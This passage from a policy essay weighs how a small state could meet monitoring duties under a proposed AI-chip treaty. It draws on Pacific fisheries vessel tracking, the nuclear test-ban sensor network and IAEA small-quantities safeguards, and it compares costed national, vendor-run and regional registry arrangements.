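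*Joint WCPFC-FFA Review of the WCPFC VMS* (Martinolich, 2011) is the fullest public evaluation. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which manages tuna fishing across the region, had been buying its own tracking service through the FFA since 2009. At the time of the review, the FFA tracked about 1,400 vessels and the WCPFC about 1,500. The review gives a price of $18 per vessel per month and suggests that an open tender could cut it to as little as $5. Vessel operators paid for the FFA's satellite airtime through an annual registration fee, so the island governments didn't have to.

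Duplicate reporting made the system more expensive than necessary. A boat might send the same position by satellite to its owner, its home government, the WCPFC and the FFA, and each message cost money, although a single message to a shared database would have been enough. Martinolich estimated the waste at $144 or more per vessel per year, or about $500,000 for the whole fleet.

When a track looks suspicious, the coastal state still has to investigate. It decides whether to send a patrol boat or an aircraft, and its own officers and courts deal with the crew. This is difficult even for a rich country. In at least two cases, an American official saw foreign boats approach the remote northern edge of US waters near Hawaii, disappear from the data for many hours and reappear on the far side. The timing did not fit a straight crossing, so they may have been fishing illegally. A Coast Guard plane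 would have cost $100,000 to send and would have had little time to search so far from base. Without up-to-date positions, it would have had no realistic chance of catching a boat fishing illegally.

To protect national waters from outside scrutiny, the rules of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) usually hid a boat's position from the commission's staff once it left the high seas. The software supplier had the data but no authority to share it. The WCPFC's tracking manager had seen about 16 cases in which boats apparently fished up to a national boundary and then disappeared from the system. He couldn't tell whether they were still transmitting and the rules had hidden them, or the crew had put a bucket over the antenna. An AI treaty could create the same problem if a vendor held the chips' readings and no government had a right to see them.

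Some officials found the shared data useless, and one told the reviewers, "I can't see anything I need to see." Others complained that the software was hard to use and that the supplier was slow to fix problems. The WCPFC could not take these complaints to the supplier directly, because the supplier's contract was with the FFA. Surveillance aircraft had also spotted vessels that did not appear in the WCPFC's system. Martinolich still thought the system arguably met the commission's basic needs, and an earlier review had credited the FFA's system with helping to control unlicensed fishing.

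The two organisations have since changed suppliers. World Fishing reports that the company Trackwell now hosts a system for both, with about 3,000 vessels actively reporting. WCPFC's *Accessing and Basic Use of Trackwell* says that an administrator in each member government decides which officials may log in. The example state could not change suppliers so easily, because only Nvidia's root of trust can authenticate its chips.

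The FFA approves transmitters, runs the tracking system and maintains the regional vessel register for its members. With New Zealand's support, it has moved the register from paper to an electronic system, according to The National's *Fisheries agency upgrades systems*. Governments still have to issue licences, patrol their waters, prosecute offenders and report changes. For example, if a vessel sinks or moves to another country's register, the government whose flag it flew must ask for its transmitter to be deactivated, according to WCPFC's *MTU Deactivation*. When a transmitter fails, the captain has to report by hand until it is repaired, as WCPFC's *What is a Vessel Monitoring System?* explains.

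Chips are harder to monitor than fishing boats. A boat's track reveals a lot about what it is doing, because it has to go where the fish are and its crew has to be on board to fish. A chip can stay in the same rack while customers abroad use it for anything. Aircraft can also spot a boat that has no transmitter, but they can't see unregistered chips in a warehouse.

The incentives also differ. Fishing companies accept tracking because they need access to the tuna, and the licence fees give island governments a reason to enforce the rules. A government that monitored AI chips would mostly be protecting other countries, and a data-centre company that disliked its fees could build somewhere else.

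### Sensors for the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996 but has not yet entered into force. The CTBTO, its preparatory organisation in Vienna, already runs a worldwide network of sensors that record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations had met the organisation's technical standards by the end of 2025.

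The stations send their data to Vienna, where the CTBTO analyses them. Within hours of a suspected test, member states receive its location, time, depth and magnitude. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, they also get the raw data so that each can judge for itself. A small state therefore does not need its own sensors or analysts to learn of a suspected test.

A state does need some capacity to check the analysis of monitoring data under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. By August 2025, 153 of the 187 states that had signed the treaty had access to the data, with about 2,000 authorised users between them. The other 34 still had no access almost 30 years after the treaty opened for signature, and some of the states with access made little use of it. These figures come from the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission*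 (2025).

To use the data properly, a government has to open a secure account, choose an institution as its national data centre, and find staff who can interpret the signals. The CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 people since 1999, an average of 68 per signatory, and still holds about 30 training events a year for data-centre staff and station operators. It also provides free software and online courses.

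In 2022 the CTBTO started a programme to help the states that were still missing out. It gives computer equipment to the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, according to CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*. By the end of 2025, 13 states had opened or reactivated accounts, 17 had set up or re-established data centres, and 19 had received equipment. Some of these states had evidently lost working arrangements they once had. An AI treaty body that trained two officials in the example state might have to train their replacements a few years later.

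Equipment also needs lasting support. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, host countries pay to run the 120 auxiliary seismic stations that supplement the main network. The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, acknowledges that this is a significant challenge for developing countries whose stations are not part of a larger network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped pay for repairs. In 2025, two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operation.

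On average, the auxiliary stations still supplied 84% of their data in 2024, compared with 88% for the main seismic stations. But a single station can send no data for months without changing the average much. The treaty body would be wise to pay for repairs to a landmark server in the example state's capital from the start, and to keep a spare nearby.

The host would still have to let the spare parts through customs. The CTBTO delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025, and it says slow customs clearance can interrupt monitoring. It negotiates agreements that exempt its equipment from taxes and duties, but only 42 of the 89 host countries have one in force.

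This central network costs far more than most small states could afford. The CTBTO had 340 staff in mid-2025 and a budget of $139 million for the year, or about $745,000 per signatory. The network spares members the work of detecting and analysing explosions, but they must still ban nuclear tests in their own law, for which the CTBTO offers a model text, and decide what to do about a suspicious event. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, although the CTBTO already has a roster of about 240 trained stand-in inspectors.

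The sensors can detect a test without the cooperation of the state that conducts it. North Korea has not signed the treaty, but the network detected all six of its announced tests. Twenty-two stations recorded the first, in 2006, and the CTBTO could place it within an area of 880 square kilometres. By the sixth, in 2017, the network had more stations and the explosion was larger, so 189 stations recorded it and the CTBTO could narrow the area to 109 square kilometres.

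If one station in the test-ban network fails or sends false data, analysts can check it against stations in other countries. A training run sends no vibrations through the ground, and almost all the direct evidence of it comes from inside the building where it happens. A treaty body would therefore have to trust equipment that the suspect might control, a problem the test-ban network largely avoids.

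The test ban also offers some evidence on whether monitoring work keeps states out of treaties. The 34 signatories without data access joined anyway. The treaty has not entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Those nine did not lack technical specialists, since all 44 had nuclear power or research reactors in the mid-1990s. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, Egypt, one of the nine, told a 2025 conference that the treaty could not be separated from disarmament and from universal membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel, also one of the nine, complained there that some monitoring stations in the Middle East did not supply data. Gaps in monitoring may thus give a reluctant government another reason to delay ratification.

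This is only weak evidence about AI, because a country with no nuclear programme gives up almost nothing by promising not to test a bomb, while the example state would have to regulate companies that already own chips.

### Lighter duties for states with little nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Since 1974 the agency has offered a Small Quantities Protocol to states that have very little such material. The limits include one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium. The protocol suspends most of the detailed procedures in a state's safeguards agreement, which sets out what the state must report and what inspectors may see.

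The original small quantities protocol let states keep small amounts of nuclear material without reporting them, according to UN News' *UN atomic watchdog strengthens safeguards against diversion of nuclear material*. It also suspended the IAEA's right to inspect, so the agency had little means of checking that a state still qualified for the exemption. In June 2005 the agency's governing board agreed that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system, according to Arms Control Today. The IAEA said at the time that 76 states had such a protocol in force.

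The board changed the standard text that September. As IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) shows, a state can no longer use the protocol if it has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one. A state that qualifies must still:

- give the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material;
- report later changes, imports and exports, which it may combine into an annual report;
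- tell the IAEA well before its material exceeds the limits, or as soon as it decides to build a facility;
- admit inspectors.

The protocol suspends procedures only in the second part of the safeguards agreement, which mainly relieves states of detailed records, frequent reports and routine inspections. The first part still applies in full and requires every state to keep a national system of accounting for nuclear material. States that already had the old protocol had to agree to the new text, because a protocol is an agreement between the state and the IAEA.

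An AI treaty could offer similar terms to a state with few chips. The state would declare its chips on joining, then update the register once a year instead of every 90 days. It could move chips within the country without advance approval, and no inspectors would live there. It would still have to control imports, admit inspectors when asked, and tell the treaty body when a company ordered more chips. Orders matter because servers can arrive within weeks, whereas a nuclear reactor takes years to build.

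The limit for this lighter treatment depends on how much computation the chips could do between checks. If F is the size of a banned training run, s is the speed of one chip and T is the time between checks, the number of chips should not exceed

N = F / (s × T)

N is about 32 H100s for MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second and is checked once a year. The draft already exempts clusters of up to 16, so a lighter protocol would help only states with a few servers, such as the country with 20 H100s at one university. Those chips would need 19 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a yearly check of their usage records should catch a prohibited run before it finished. But they could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in six days, so the university would have to keep its runs below that or apply for approval like anyone else.

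The limit would be higher if an agreement banned only larger runs. It would be about 320 H100s if the ban began at 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 32,000 if it began at 10²⁷ FLOP. At the higher threshold, the example state could qualify with all 2,000 of its chips, although a lower threshold for licensing might still apply.

A small stock of chips can become more dangerous over time, unlike a small stock of nuclear material. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for a bomb, so a state with one kilogram stays well short however long it waits. Twenty chips can continue training the same model every day. Their owner could also rent thousands more abroad, which would count towards another country's limit. An annual check would therefore have to cover what the chips had done and any saved models the owner had received from elsewhere.

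### One state, three arrangements

Under MIRI's draft, the example state has too many chips for the lighter protocol, so it would need another way to reduce the work. Suppose it has nine neighbours, each with 2,000 H100s. Each state could run a national registry that receives its chips' reports. The chips could instead report to Nvidia, or the ten states could create a regional body to keep one registry and read the reports for all of them.

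Nobody has costed these arrangements, so all the staff numbers and costs here are illustrative. A national registry might need six officials and two engineers to interpret the reports, or 80 people across ten states. If Nvidia interpreted the reports, the states would need only the 60 officials. A regional body might employ 15 people, while each state kept a lawyer and three customs officers, for a total of 55.

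The table shows who would carry out each duty.

| Duty | National registry | Reports to Nvidia | Regional body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the law | State | State | State, using a shared model law |
| Find the chips on joining | State, with borrowed experts | Nvidia counts chips that respond; state looks for the rest | Regional team searches; state supplies the warrants |
| Update the register | State | Nvidia confirms responding chips; state records owners and addresses | Regional body, once the state reports changes |
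| Control imports and transfers | State customs | State customs, with Nvidia's records if it shares them | State customs, with a register that covers the neighbours |
| Read the chips' reports | State engineers | Nvidia | Regional engineers |
| Admit inspectors | State | State | State, with regional staff as escorts |
| Answer complaints | State | State, after getting data from Nvidia | Regional body drafts the answer; state gets company records |
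| Punish violations | State police and courts | State police and courts | State police and courts, with regional expert witnesses |

The regional body would need only five fewer posts than reporting to Nvidia, but the states would control it. It could also keep specialists more easily than a national office could. Two engineers in one small country might wait months between complaints and leave for better-paid work at the cloud company they were supposed to check. A regional team would see more cases and could send an engineer from another country.

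If somebody complained that the example state's cloud company had trained a model without approval the previous weekend, the state would have only days to respond. With a national registry, its two engineers could start on the signed reports at once, provided at least one of them was available. If the reports went to Nvidia, an official would have to ask a foreign company for them and might have no legal right to an answer in time.

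A regional duty officer could acknowledge the complaint on the state's behalf while an engineer looked up which chips had been training. The state's lawyer would then order the cloud company to hand over its customer records, because the regional body would have no power to do so. If either the regional body or the lawyer missed the deadline, the state would presumably still be in breach.

A shared register would also help customs. If 24 chips left one member for another, officials in both countries could see the same entry, and the regional body would notice if nobody recorded their arrival. A national register would show only that the chips had left. A smuggler could still send chips to a country outside the region.

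The body could charge chip owners a fee, as the FFA charges vessel operators. If each of its 15 employees cost $100,000 a year, including equipment and travel, the total would be $1.5 million, or $75 for each of the 20,000 chips. That is 0.25% of the price of an H100. Owners in the example state would pay a total of $150,000 a year. A fee this low probably wouldn't drive a data centre away, but all ten states would have to charge it, because a state that didn't could attract the others' customers with its lower costs.

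The ten governments would also have to trust one another. If nine of them owned 500 chips each and the tenth owned 15,500, the tenth would pay most of the fees and might expect investigators to leave its companies alone. Neighbours might excuse each other's violations, so the Technical Body would need its own access to the signed reports. Some governments would refuse to let a neighbouring rival see when their telecoms company was busy. The regional body could give each government only its own country's data, but the body's staff would need to see every country's data. Otherwise they could lose track of a suspicious chip at a border, as the WCPFC's staff lost track of boats.

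A regional body could negotiate for 20,000 chips instead of 2,000 and pay for a second attestation service that no member could justify alone, but its members would still depend on Nvidia's keys and firmware. The WCPFC's experience suggests that the body should write down what it needs before choosing a supplier, and sign its own contract with any supplier it chooses.

Ten governments could not set all this up quickly. The FFA already existed when its members began considering satellite tracking in the 1980s, but they had no working system until the 1990s. The example state would probably need help from the Technical Body's staff to declare its chips within the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows. Those staff could keep the register until a regional body was ready to take over.
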